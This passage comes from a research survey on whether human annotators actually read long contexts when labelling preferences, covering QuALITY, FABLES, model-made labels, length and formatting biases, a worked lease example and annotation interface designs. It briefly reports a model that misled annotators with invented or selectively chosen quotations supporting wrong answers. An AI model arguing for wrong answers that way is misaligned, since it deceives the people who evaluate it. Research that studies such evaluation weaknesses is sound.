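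Answers to QuALITY's questions are much harder to find by searching, but most of the questions don't depend on the whole text either. Workers in the untimed check estimated that 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easier ones required at least a third of the text. These estimates are rough, since workers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. *L-Eval* (2023), a test for language models that reuses 202 of the questions, likewise reports that most of them can be answered from extracted paragraphs.

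A short passage can be enough to answer a question and still be hard to find, which may be why people who skimmed did poorly. One QuALITY question is why a character named Syme accepted a mission with another named Tate. The correct option is that Syme expected to collect a reward along the way. Searching for "Tate" could bring up every scene with that character, and the paragraph with the answer might not contain the word "mission" or "reward". Someone who has read the story knows roughly where to look.

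Pang and colleagues argue that excerpts are not enough, even when the search that finds them is unrealistically good. They used the correct answer to select the most relevant 300 words of each text. Given these excerpts, the best language model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, well below people who had read the whole text. However, language models in 2021 were poor at reading comprehension, so some of these errors may have occurred even though the excerpt contained the necessary information.

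How well searching a document works often depends on the response. If the response quotes the document, the annotator can search for the quotation, and an invented one will produce no match. This would have exposed some of the evidence that misled Wen and colleagues' annotators. But their model also supported wrong answers with genuine but selective quotations. A search would find those quotations and make the answer look better supported than it was.

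### Annotators who had already read the book

Summaries of whole books are the extreme case. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided paying annotators to read the books by recruiting 14 people who said they had recently read particular novels for pleasure. The 26 books averaged about 121,000 tokens. The study used only books published in 2023 or 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them.

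Five language models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into separate claims. Annotators marked each claim as faithful to the book, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave their reasons, and quoted supporting passages where they could. They already knew the story and had the full text for reference, but the work still took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, or $40 per summary. An average reader would have needed more than six extra hours to read the book first.

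The annotators' comments show how having already read the book helped them judge claims. One could tell right away whether abstract claims were true, such as one that the book deals with the scars of colonialism, but had trouble finding quotations to prove it. Another said that an accurate citation for claims about writing style would be the entire book. Of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analyzed, about half could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, while 37% contradicted something the book states directly. Someone searching the text for contradictions would probably find many of the directly contradicted claims but miss many of those that require indirect reasoning.

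Important omissions are even harder to find by searching. Annotators complained of them in 52% of summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful of the five models, and in 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also noticed that some summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book. An annotator who only looked up a summary's claims could have found them all accurate and missed both problems.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether language models could check the claims, using 723 claims about seven books. The scores below combine the share of unfaithful claims that a model flagged with the share of the claims it flagged that were in fact unfaithful. A perfect score is 1.

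| Model | What it had to check the claim against | Score on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages from a keyword search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the annotators | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | As much of the book as would fit | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | As much of the book as would fit | 0.58 |

Quotations chosen by people who knew the book helped GPT-4 Turbo no more than passages found by keyword search. A short quotation that is enough evidence for someone who remembers the story may mean little on its own. These models date from early 2024 and are now far behind the best ones, but the advantage of having the whole text is consistent with the annotators' comments.

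Kim and colleagues relied on people's word that they had read the books, and someone who finished a novel months ago may have forgotten minor details. Recruiting people who have already read a text also works only for texts that people read by choice. Few annotators will happen to have read a particular lease or a company's internal reports.

Each annotator in the study judged five summaries of the same book, which is a more widely useful feature of its design. Untimed workers on QuALITY similarly answered 20 questions after one reading, so reading a 16-minute text took them less than a minute per question. Preference datasets that give annotators a new document with every pair of responses don't save this time.

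### Labels made by models

Human preference datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference with its 2,000-word cap, have mostly kept to shorter contexts. For longer ones, researchers increasingly use models to produce the labels. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) state that "human annotation is infeasible at scale" for long contexts, and give the example of AI research agents whose working records exceed 10,000 tokens.

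They offer no figures for this, so the following is a rough estimate. Reading 10,000 tokens takes about half an hour. If one annotator read a different context of that length for each of 33,000 comparisons, the reading would take about 17,000 hours. At $20 an hour, the minimum that Surge AI paid in Bowman and colleagues' study, it would cost about $350,000. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the longest that LongRM covers, it would take roughly 220,000 hours and cost $4.4 million. Most university teams could not afford either, but a leading AI developer could, so "infeasible" is better understood as "too expensive for most researchers".

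Tang and colleagues used three methods to avoid human labels:

- For their test of reward models, they took questions about long texts from existing datasets, had several language models answer them, and ranked the answers with automatic measures. For summaries, the measure was ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order in the summary and in a reference answer.
- For the first stage of training, they picked out the parts of a long context that mattered for the judgment and had a strong model judge the responses from those alone. They then put the discarded text back, which produced a long example with a label made from a short one.
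- For the second stage, several existing reward models scored each response separately, and the researchers took the preference that the most consistent scores supported.

The method for the first training stage is a form of searching and has the same weakness. It works when a few passages are enough to judge the answer and someone can identify them in advance, but it's less suited to judging whether a summary left something out. A summary can also score well on ROUGE-L by sharing many words with the reference and still get a fact wrong.

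Existing models did badly on the resulting test. Tang and colleagues examined four of them closely, and the best was almost always right on questions about a single document when the context was under 1,000 tokens. By 4,000 tokens, all four had fallen below 50% on a choice between two responses. Tang and colleagues call this near-random, but it partly reflects models failing to answer in the required format. One scored 0% on the longest reasoning tasks, far worse than guessing. Training by Tang and colleagues improved scores, but their best trained model averaged 43.9% across all the tasks, where random choice would give 37.5%. Errors in the automatic labels may also have lowered scores.

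In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) used a single strong model, OpenAI's o3, to compare pairs of responses based on web search results, restaurant data or news articles. The model checked for invented content, missing content, wordiness and, for the web questions, proper citation of sources. The researchers ran each comparison three times and kept the majority verdict, which gave them 33,000 labeled pairs for training.

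Zhang and colleagues also compared o3's judgments with those of people. Three annotators who had majored in journalism judged each of 300 pairs, and their majority choice matched o3's 81% of the time. That is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the annotators took or how much of the source material they read, so a shared preference for polished responses could explain some of the agreement.

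The contexts were also fairly short. The researchers trained their reward model on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, which a person can read in about 13 minutes. Their human check therefore supports using o3 for documents that annotators could have read themselves, but provides little evidence about the much longer ones for which model judges are supposed to be necessary.

The case for using models as judges is already strong for documents of moderate length. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full QuALITY texts and two possible answers, it chose correctly 92% to 95% of the time. Wen and colleagues' annotators, who had three minutes and a model's argument to assess, were right 57% to 59% of the time before training. GPT-4o was not given a misleading argument, and it may have seen QuALITY's public answers in training. But the gap is so large that a model with the whole text is probably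 a better judge of these questions than a person who has time to read only a fifth of it.

For book-length texts, researchers could check model judges against people who know the material, as Kim and colleagues did. At their cost of $40 per summary, having one such reader assess 300 pairs of book summaries would cost about $24,000.

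## How partial reading biases labels toward length, style and confidence

Annotators who skim or skip the context can still see which response is longer, tidier or more confident. When many of them rely on these features, their errors favor the same kinds of responses. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct these errors, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many labels.

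### A worked example

In this example with made-up numbers, a user uploads a lease and asks about the notice period. Response A gives the wrong period, with neat headings and a confident tone, while response B gives the correct one in a plain sentence. Suppose B's accuracy is worth 2 points to annotators who use the lease and nothing to those who don't, while A's headings and tone are worth 1 point to everyone. Annotators choose according to the logistic function $\sigma$, which also links scores to choices in a reward model.

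For an annotator who uses the lease, B leads by 2 − 1 = 1 point, and $\sigma(1)$ gives B a 73% chance. For an annotator who doesn't, A leads by 1 point, and $\sigma(-1)$ gives B a 27% chance. If 30% of annotators use the lease, B wins a single label with probability

$$p = 0.3 \times 0.731 + 0.7 \times 0.269 = 0.408$$

The better response gets only 41% of the labels, even though annotators who use the lease usually choose it.

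A majority vote among three annotators makes this worse. B wins if all three pick it, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.068 + 0.295 = 0.363$$

B therefore wins 36% of three-person votes, 28% of nine-person votes and about 3% of votes among 101 people. Majority voting helps only when a typical label is more likely to be right than wrong, which in this example requires more than half of the annotators to use the lease.

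High agreement is no protection either. Two annotators agree when both pick B or both pick A, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Share of annotators who use the lease | B wins a single label | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 61% |
| 30% | 41% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 73% | 61% |

Annotators agree equally often when nobody uses the lease and when everybody does. When 30% use it, an annotator who uses it agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 46% of the time, and one who doesn't agrees 54% of the time. A developer who dropped the annotators with the lowest agreement would therefore tend to lose the ones who read the lease. Agreement would rise toward 61% while B's share of the labels fell toward 27%. So it is not reassuring that word coverage was unrelated to agreement in PreferRead.

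The bias carries over to the reward model. A would score 0.37 points ahead of B if the model's scores matched the single labels, and 0.56 points ahead if they matched the three-person votes. The gap is larger with the votes because majority voting discards the choices of the minority who picked B.

### A formal account of limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyzes this problem mathematically. The analysis uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing one response divided by the probability of choosing the other. A 50% chance gives log odds of 0, and a 73% chance gives log odds of 1. Xing assumes that

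$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\ell$ is the log odds of choosing a response. $\Delta$ is how much better that response is in the eyes of someone who has taken in everything relevant. The attention multiplier $\beta$, which is never negative, determines how much of this difference reaches the choice. The default $\eta$ covers whatever sways annotators without careful evaluation, such as the order or format of the responses.

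In the lease example, $\Delta$ is 2 and $\eta$ is −1 for response B. The multiplier is 1 for annotators who use the lease and 0 for the rest. The pooled choices of both groups look like those of a single annotator with a multiplier of about 0.31.

The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of getting the information. In Xing's version, an annotator maximizes the expected payoff minus $\kappa$ times the amount of information taken in, and $\beta$ equals $1/\kappa$. If information takes twice as much effort to get, perhaps because the document is harder to search, attention halves. However, Xing says the theory motivates the formula without fully justifying it, because the derivation covers choices given one particular state of the evidence, not the average over everything an annotator might have found.

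Annotators may split evenly because two responses are equally good, or because one is much better but the difference is hard to find. Standard Bradley-Terry training treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate quality, attention and defaults, because any set of quality scores can explain the same choices if the defaults are suitable. In the lease example, B would also get 41% if everyone had read the lease carefully and slightly preferred A. Collecting more labels would measure the 41% more precisely but could not rule out this explanation.

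Low attention also makes each label less informative. With known attention and defaults, the information that one label carries about $\Delta$ is

$$\beta^2 q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability of choosing the response. Near an even split, halving attention means that developers need about four times as many labels. Suppose they want to know which of two responses is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, when the true difference is 1 and there is no default. Xing's lower bound works out to 4 labels if $\beta$ is 1 and 325 if it is 0.1. If annotators also have a strong enough default toward the worse response, no number of labels is sufficient.

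Attention that varies from pair to pair can distort a ranking even without a default. In an example from Xing's paper, three responses to the same prompt have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The best response beats each of the others about 60% of the time, but the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, and the middle response's large margin over the worst raises its score to about 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the best response and 0 for the worst. This distortion requires comparisons among several responses to one prompt, and many datasets have only one pair per prompt.

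A default shared by all annotators is harder to detect because their choices can be consistent with each other and still biased. If everyone adds a fixed bonus for length, a set of scores that includes the bonus can reproduce their choices perfectly.

Xing looked for inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena. If a single score per model explained the votes, model A's advantage over model C, measured in log odds, would equal A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models, after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds did not fit any set of scores. Simulations with sampling noise alone averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%.

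The misfit is real but tiny, and limited attention is only one possible cause. One model might be better at code and another at prose, so results would depend on which prompts each pair received. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across prompts and annotators could produce the same pattern. The result also weakened and was no longer statistically significant when ties counted as half a win for each model.

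Xing's other dataset comes from a visual task in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The sensitivity of their choices to the true difference varied sixfold across people. With a one-step difference and no default, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Response times also reflected the size of the difference, at 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

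These choices are much simpler than annotation, and Kaufmann and colleagues found no such benefit from response times in MultiPref. Neither of Xing's datasets includes a measure of how much context anyone read, so the paper is better evidence of how limited attention could affect labels than of how often it does.

### Length, formatting and confidence in real labels

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also skewed their judgments of which responses contained errors. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency, which are easy to miss without checking. Because the researchers varied assertiveness deliberately, this is stronger evidence of its effect than a correlation in an existing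 dataset. The bias may not come from partial reading, though, because someone who doesn't know the subject might trust a confident answer even after reading all of it.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that longer responses were chosen more often than shorter ones in preference datasets, which lets reward models learn length as a substitute for quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar results from several later studies and reports that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight skew in the labels.

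More recent work has looked for other features without deciding in advance which ones to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses in seven datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a model that breaks complex data into a small number of recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers then estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

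| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 points |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 points |
| Reddit comments | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 points |

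Annotators favored structured formatting across datasets, but whether they favored confident responses depended on the setting. In PRISM, where the instructions encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, annotators tended to reject responses that took a firm side. This suggests that annotators don't simply fall back on a confident tone whenever they haven't read carefully, since they would then favor confidence in every dataset.

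Some patterns suggest that annotators did use the prompt. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, even though most of these annotators described themselves as politically center or left. From the examples, it seemed to Movva and colleagues that sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. Annotators would have to at least glance at the prompt to notice this. But a reward model could learn to penalize the topic itself, even in answers to people who asked about it.

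*Dataset Featurization* (2025) likewise found that clear, distinct sections predicted preference in HH-RLHF, and that longer, more detailed text predicted it in a dataset of Reddit comments. However, the strongest positive feature in HH-RLHF was educational content, which depends on more than appearance.

In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), preferred responses were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical qualities. Responses to longer case descriptions had far more failures of accuracy and harmlessness. But the negative link between preference and safety scores appeared for both shorter and longer cases, so it doesn't seem to depend on having a lot to read.

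### Predicting labels from the responses alone

If annotators ignored the prompt, a model should be able to predict their choices just as well without it. Movva and colleagues tested this using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings of the two responses alone predicted preferences about as well as embeddings that also included the prompt, and adding the prompt didn't consistently help across the seven datasets.

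This is weaker evidence of skimming than it appears. The researchers note that a response often reveals its prompt. For example, one that begins by recommending a trip to Rome for under $1,000 reveals both the destination and the budget. General-purpose embeddings may also fail to capture whether a response meets a condition in the prompt, in which case adding the prompt wouldn't help even if every annotator had checked that condition. The researchers also left out questions with correct answers, which removed many of the cases where checking matters most.

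Language models predict annotators' choices imperfectly even when given both the conversation and the response. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on HH-RLHF with this full input, and none reached an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best result to 0.84, but each had only a weak effect by itself. A simple preference for length therefore explains little of this dataset. The size of the gain is surprising, since a model can already infer length from the text.

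*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) removed parts of the responses instead of the prompt. On the safety part of RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, reward models scored 0.79 when trained on full Reddit comments, 0.80 when trained on only the first half of each comment, and 0.76 when trained on only the first quarter.

Most of the useful signal seems to come early, as we would expect if people judged comments by their openings. PreferRead's annotators also skipped the ends of responses more often. But a well-written comment usually starts well, so people who read to the end might produce the same pattern. The labels here come from Reddit votes, and voters don't have to read both comments before voting.

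A better test would compare two sets of labels for the same pairs, one from hurried annotators and one from people who were shown to have read the context. The responses would then contain the same information about the prompt in both sets. If a model that saw only the responses predicted the hurried labels better, the difference would be hard to explain without skimming, unless the hurried labels were more consistent for some other reason.

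### Whether reward models respond to the prompt

Reward models can ignore the prompt even when annotators have read it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain that most pairs of responses appear only once in the training data. A model can therefore reduce its loss by learning which responses tend to win, without learning how this depends on the prompt. They took a strong public reward model and replaced prompts in its training data with others from the same dataset. The score gaps between paired responses still centered on their original values.

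They then tested training on labels that clearly depended on the prompt. They took half of a set of Reddit comparisons and added a copy of each one with the label reversed. Each copied prompt also asked for a response as long or as short as possible, whichever made the reversed label correct. A model that used the prompt could have learned from both versions, but the model trained in the ordinary way learned a strong preference based on the responses alone. Its average score on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% when it was trained only on the original data. The model was small, with one billion parameters, but the result shows that training can fail to teach a model to use the context even when the labels reflect it.

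To reduce this problem, Mao and colleagues split each score gap into a part that depends only on the responses and a part that depends on the prompt. They estimate the response-only part as the amount they must subtract from the gap to give both responses an equal predicted chance of being preferred, on average, across prompts that could plausibly have produced both. They then concentrate training on pairs where this part is small. In a set of Reddit comparisons where the longer response won 80% of the time, their method raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%.

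In a different test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that reward models gave responses lower scores when they were paired with the wrong prompts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because scores can fall without changing which response ranks higher. If two responses score 5 and 3 with the right prompt and 1 and −1 with the wrong one, both have lost 4 points, but the first is still 2 points ahead.

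*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a similar split in reward models for mathematics. Removing the question had little effect on how well the models selected solutions, but replacing it with another question hurt selection the most. Because the models judged mathematical reasoning rather than human preferences, this result can't show what annotators read. It does show that a judge can rely mainly on the answer and still detect an obvious mismatch with the question.

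*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested reward models on choices that should reverse when the prompt changes. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying qualities such as formality, conciseness and technical detail. They then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

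The design makes it easy to detect a model that ignores the prompt. Each pair of responses appears under two prompts, and each response is correct for one of them. A model that always picks the same response is right exactly half of the time, however attractive that response is. With four responses to choose from, it is right 25% of the time.

The best of 24 reward models was right in 69.97% of pairs, and the best result with four responses was 49.27%. If a model used the prompt correctly in a share $r$ of pairs and ignored it in the rest, its accuracy would be $r + (1-r)/2$, so 70% would correspond to using the prompt in 40% of pairs. The 40% figure is only one interpretation of the score, because a model may also consider the prompt and misjudge it. One model that rated each response separately scored 44%, below chance, probably because it often gave two responses the same rating and the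 test counts ties as errors.

These prompts state or strongly imply the desired style, which should be easier to use than a clause in a long lease. The poor scores suggest that many reward models have learned a general standard for good responses and only partly adapt it to the request. But RMGAP doesn't show whether this comes from the annotators, the training method or a lack of pairs that require such distinctions. Zhou and Li tested only models, and people who read the same prompts might do much better.

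### Liking detail for good reasons

People may choose longer responses because they want detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that people often prefer a thorough explanation with evidence to a vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for more. It leaves open whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero. Formatting choices can also reflect real preferences. Community Alignment's annotators strongly favored bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

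*One Bias After Another* (2026) cites work that explains length effects by separating a response's desirability from the amount of information it contains. A longer response may win because it contains more information, so penalizing every extra word would also penalize the information. The paper aims to keep length from affecting the scores of equally correct answers, so that extra words alone can't lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect one. It doesn't aim for complete neutrality about length.

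*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods for reducing the effect of length that weakened the link between length and score but also lowered accuracy in predicting preferences. On prompts where annotators favored the longer response, failures more than doubled. This would make sense if annotators had good reasons for preferring longer responses. But accuracy here means agreement with annotators' choices, so removing a real bias from the reward model would also lower it.

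When length is a useful guide to quality, it can also hide the harm from skimming. In the lease example, suppose the better-looking response also fits the context better in 80% of pairs. In those pairs, its lead is 3 points for annotators who use the context and 1 point for the rest, so they choose it 95% and 73% of the time, respectively. If 30% of annotators use the context, 80% of the labels for these pairs are correct. In the other 20% of pairs, where appearance and fit conflict, only 41% are correct. Overall accuracy is still 72%, but most labels are wrong in the pairs where the context matters most.

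Some biases require annotators to have read the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of preference. A hired annotator has to read those beliefs before rewarding agreement with them, so skimming would probably weaken this bias. Similarly, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature in LMArena, lowering a response's win rate by 31 points, although many refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. The users had written the requests themselves, so they presumably knew what they wanted.

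In Contextualized Evaluations, annotators cited surface features less often when they had the context, so a fixed taste for detail doesn't fully explain their judgments. However, they also had to check each response against the context, which may have caused some of the drop.

### Labels without a settled preference

Some annotators may have no preference to express, however carefully they read. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about how harmful prompts are. In both, some people rated the same or similar items more than once, on scales of about 100 points. The researchers counted two ratings of similar items by one person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

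An analysis of 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated an identical prompt and response inconsistently classified 57% as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Skimming is unlikely to explain this, because there was so little text to read.

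Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inattention could explain the inconsistencies. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content. This is persuasive for short items, but passing an attention check doesn't show that someone read a long document. One of their examples is also probably a case of careless reading, in which the same person scored a response that merely repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The percentages apply only to cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of PRISM's ratings don't reflect an opinion.

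The lack of a settled preference has a different effect on labels than skimming does. Suppose that in the lease example 30% of annotators use the lease, 40% go by appearance and 30% pick at random. B then wins 48% of the labels:

$$0.3 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.269 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.477$$

People who choose at random favor neither response, so they cannot by themselves produce a preference for length. Replacing some of the skimmers with them brings the labels closer to an even split.

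Preferences that people construct on the spot can be biased. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people build them from whatever stands out at the time. In a comparison of two long responses, that could easily be the headings or the confident tone. An annotator might read a whole lease, find both answers acceptable and choose the one with better formatting, which is the same label a skimmer would give.

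In PluriHarms, people who rated less consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining judgments were more accurate, since consistent people may hold stricter views.

### How to isolate skimming

To separate skimming from these other explanations, researchers would need to vary the context and the appearance of the responses independently. The experiment with two versions of a lease, which differ only in the notice period, is a starting point. In the worked example, B wins 41% of the labels when the lease supports it. When the lease supports A, A leads by 3 points among annotators who use the lease and by 1 point among those who don't, so B wins 20% of the labels.

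Only annotators who use the lease contribute to the difference between these figures. If their share is $r$, the difference is

$$r\,[\sigma(1) - \sigma(-3)] = 0.3 \times 0.684 = 0.205$$

Researchers could measure the quantity in brackets using a group shown to have read the clause. Dividing 20.5 points by that group's 68.4 points recovers the 30%. A general preference for long responses affects choices under both versions, but it doesn't by itself reduce the lease's effect, because the comparison group should share that preference.

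Annotators with no settled preference would show no difference between the versions, just as skimmers would, so the researchers would also need a short-context condition. Some annotators would see the notice clause in a 50-word extract and others would see it in the full lease, with the same two responses. Those who don't care about the notice period would ignore it in both conditions, while skimmers would use it in the extract but miss it in the full lease. The drop in $r$ from the extract to the full lease would measure how much the longer text reduced the use of context, whether because annotators stopped reading or because they read the clause and lost track of it. Recording whether they reached the clause would help separate those two causes.

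The researchers could also swap the formatting and length of the two responses while leaving each response's notice period unchanged. This would show how much appearance determines the choice when annotators miss the clause, and whether padding alone can make them prefer a wrong answer.

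## Interfaces meant to make annotators use the context

Developers who suspect annotators are skimming can redesign the annotation page so that annotators have to do something with the context before they choose. The right design depends on whether annotators fail to see, understand or use the relevant text. PreferRead's cursor method, for example, records what annotators saw but cannot make them understand or use it.

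Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging web pages and summaries. Researchers usually measured accuracy, agreement or time, and almost never how much of the text people read.

### Questions before the choice

In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (2008), Kittur, Chi and Suh asked workers to rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles and compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. In the first experiment, workers also had to write how each article could be improved. Nearly half of these comments were empty, unhelpful or pasted from one article to the next.

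In the second experiment, workers had to count an article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords summarizing it before they rated it. Counting made them look through the page, and choosing keywords required some understanding of the content. The researchers wanted a convincing fake answer to take as much effort as an honest one.

| | Comment only | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
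| Invalid written answers | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings completed in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time per article | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The questions nearly tripled the median time. Some of the extra time must have gone into counting, and even in the full four minutes, an annotator reading at average speed could read only about 1,000 words.

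The improvement in quality is less certain than it looks in the table. Kittur and colleagues ran the experiments one after the other and did not assign workers to them at random. They also judged validity from suggestions for improvement in one experiment and from summaries in the other. With only 14 articles, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

The questions may also have driven careless workers away. In the first experiment, eight workers produced 73% of the suspect answers. In the second, the average number of articles per worker fell from 3.6 to 2.2, and far fewer workers rated many articles. Losing careless workers helps a developer, but it doesn't show that the questions made anyone read more closely.

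In preference annotation, the content of the question matters. An annotator can count the sections of a lease by scrolling through it, but has to understand the notice clause to say how much notice a tenant must give after the first year. The question about notice also directs the annotator to that clause, so the annotator may label that point more accurately but leave the rest of the lease unread. Someone also has to read the lease to write the question.

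### Reasons and quoted evidence

Developers can also ask annotators to explain their choices, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, but annotators can have a language model write the explanation. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compared human and AI writing, ran every explanation through an AI-text detector and excluded participants who had used AI to write theirs.

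A quotation from the document is harder to fake, because software can check that the words appear there. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tested requiring quotations from Mechanical Turk workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, such as adopting a dog. Some workers only gave a rating, while others also pasted two or three sentences from the page to support it. In a third version, reviewers saw the page, the first worker's rating and the quotation, and could change the rating. The researchers used 700 pages and compared the results with labels from trusted assessors.

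| Design | Accuracy with one worker | Accuracy with five workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 86% |
| Rating and quotation | 80% | 92% |

Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. Each review took about 26 seconds, roughly as long as a new judgment. McDonnell and colleagues report that reviewing corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. That would give a final accuracy of 96%, so the 82% seems to be the result for four reviewers together, and a single reviewer would correct fewer errors.

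The researchers ignored the content of the quotations when they calculated the accuracies in the table, so any gain came from workers having to find a quotation. But the 15-point gain for single workers may be too high. If five independent workers were each right 65% of the time, a simple majority would be right about 76% of the time. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) report 84% in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, an expanded version of the study. The gain for groups of five is probably a safer guide, at 6 to 8 points depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

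Supplying quotations added little time for experienced workers, who averaged 29 seconds with quotations and 27 without. These workers had each completed at least 20 tasks, and together made about half of all the judgments. They were slower at first, and took longer to speed up when they had to supply quotations.

An average reader covers about 115 words in 29 seconds, so these workers probably searched most pages for a usable passage rather than reading them through. Searching works well for judging relevance, because one good passage can be enough to decide. It is riskier with a lease, where an annotator might paste in the general notice clause and never reach an exception three pages later. A quotation also can't show that a summary includes everything important.

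Kutlu and colleagues found no evidence that the quotation task had attracted more experienced workers, although they had lost more than half of the data by the time they checked. They acknowledge that equal pay for the two tasks may have affected the comparison. They also tried discarding ratings whose quotations overlapped little with other workers' quotations, which raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. A later study found that the same filter lowered accuracy. The filter could also be risky for long documents, because if only one person finds an exception, they will quote a different passage from everyone else and their rating may be discarded.

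The added time may not be as small in other tasks either. Kutlu and colleagues note that providing supporting evidence doubled annotation time in a 2007 study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, in which annotators highlighted several words or phrases in each movie review.

### Checklists and guidelines for each item

A checklist is meant for annotators who have read the context but might not apply it. Contextualized Evaluations used constraint checks this way, but its experiment could not isolate their effect.

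Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested a related design while building better reward models. For each comparison, language models wrote a guideline for choosing between the responses, listed the qualities the user would want, and labeled the task type, how objective the choice was and how controversial it was. Under the full protocol, annotators could also use search engines and language models. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they remained responsible for the final choice.

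The researchers started with a trained reward model and added human labels made with different amounts of help. The scores are averages over several standard tests of reward models.

| Help given to annotators | Reward-model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Guideline and other attributes added | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol with outside tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

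These scores measure the reward models trained on the labels, not how much the annotators read. The attributes may have helped annotators notice an instruction they had overlooked in the conversation, or may only have made them more consistent. Tools can also improve a label without making the annotator read more closely. For example, an annotator who looks up a date may correct a factual error while ignoring half of the user's request.

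The same annotators labeled three sets of comparisons, each with a different amount of help. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The attributes improved on plain annotation by only 0.7 points, so much of that gain could come from differences between the sets. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which are harder to explain this way, but it is not possible to tell from the experiment which tool produced them.

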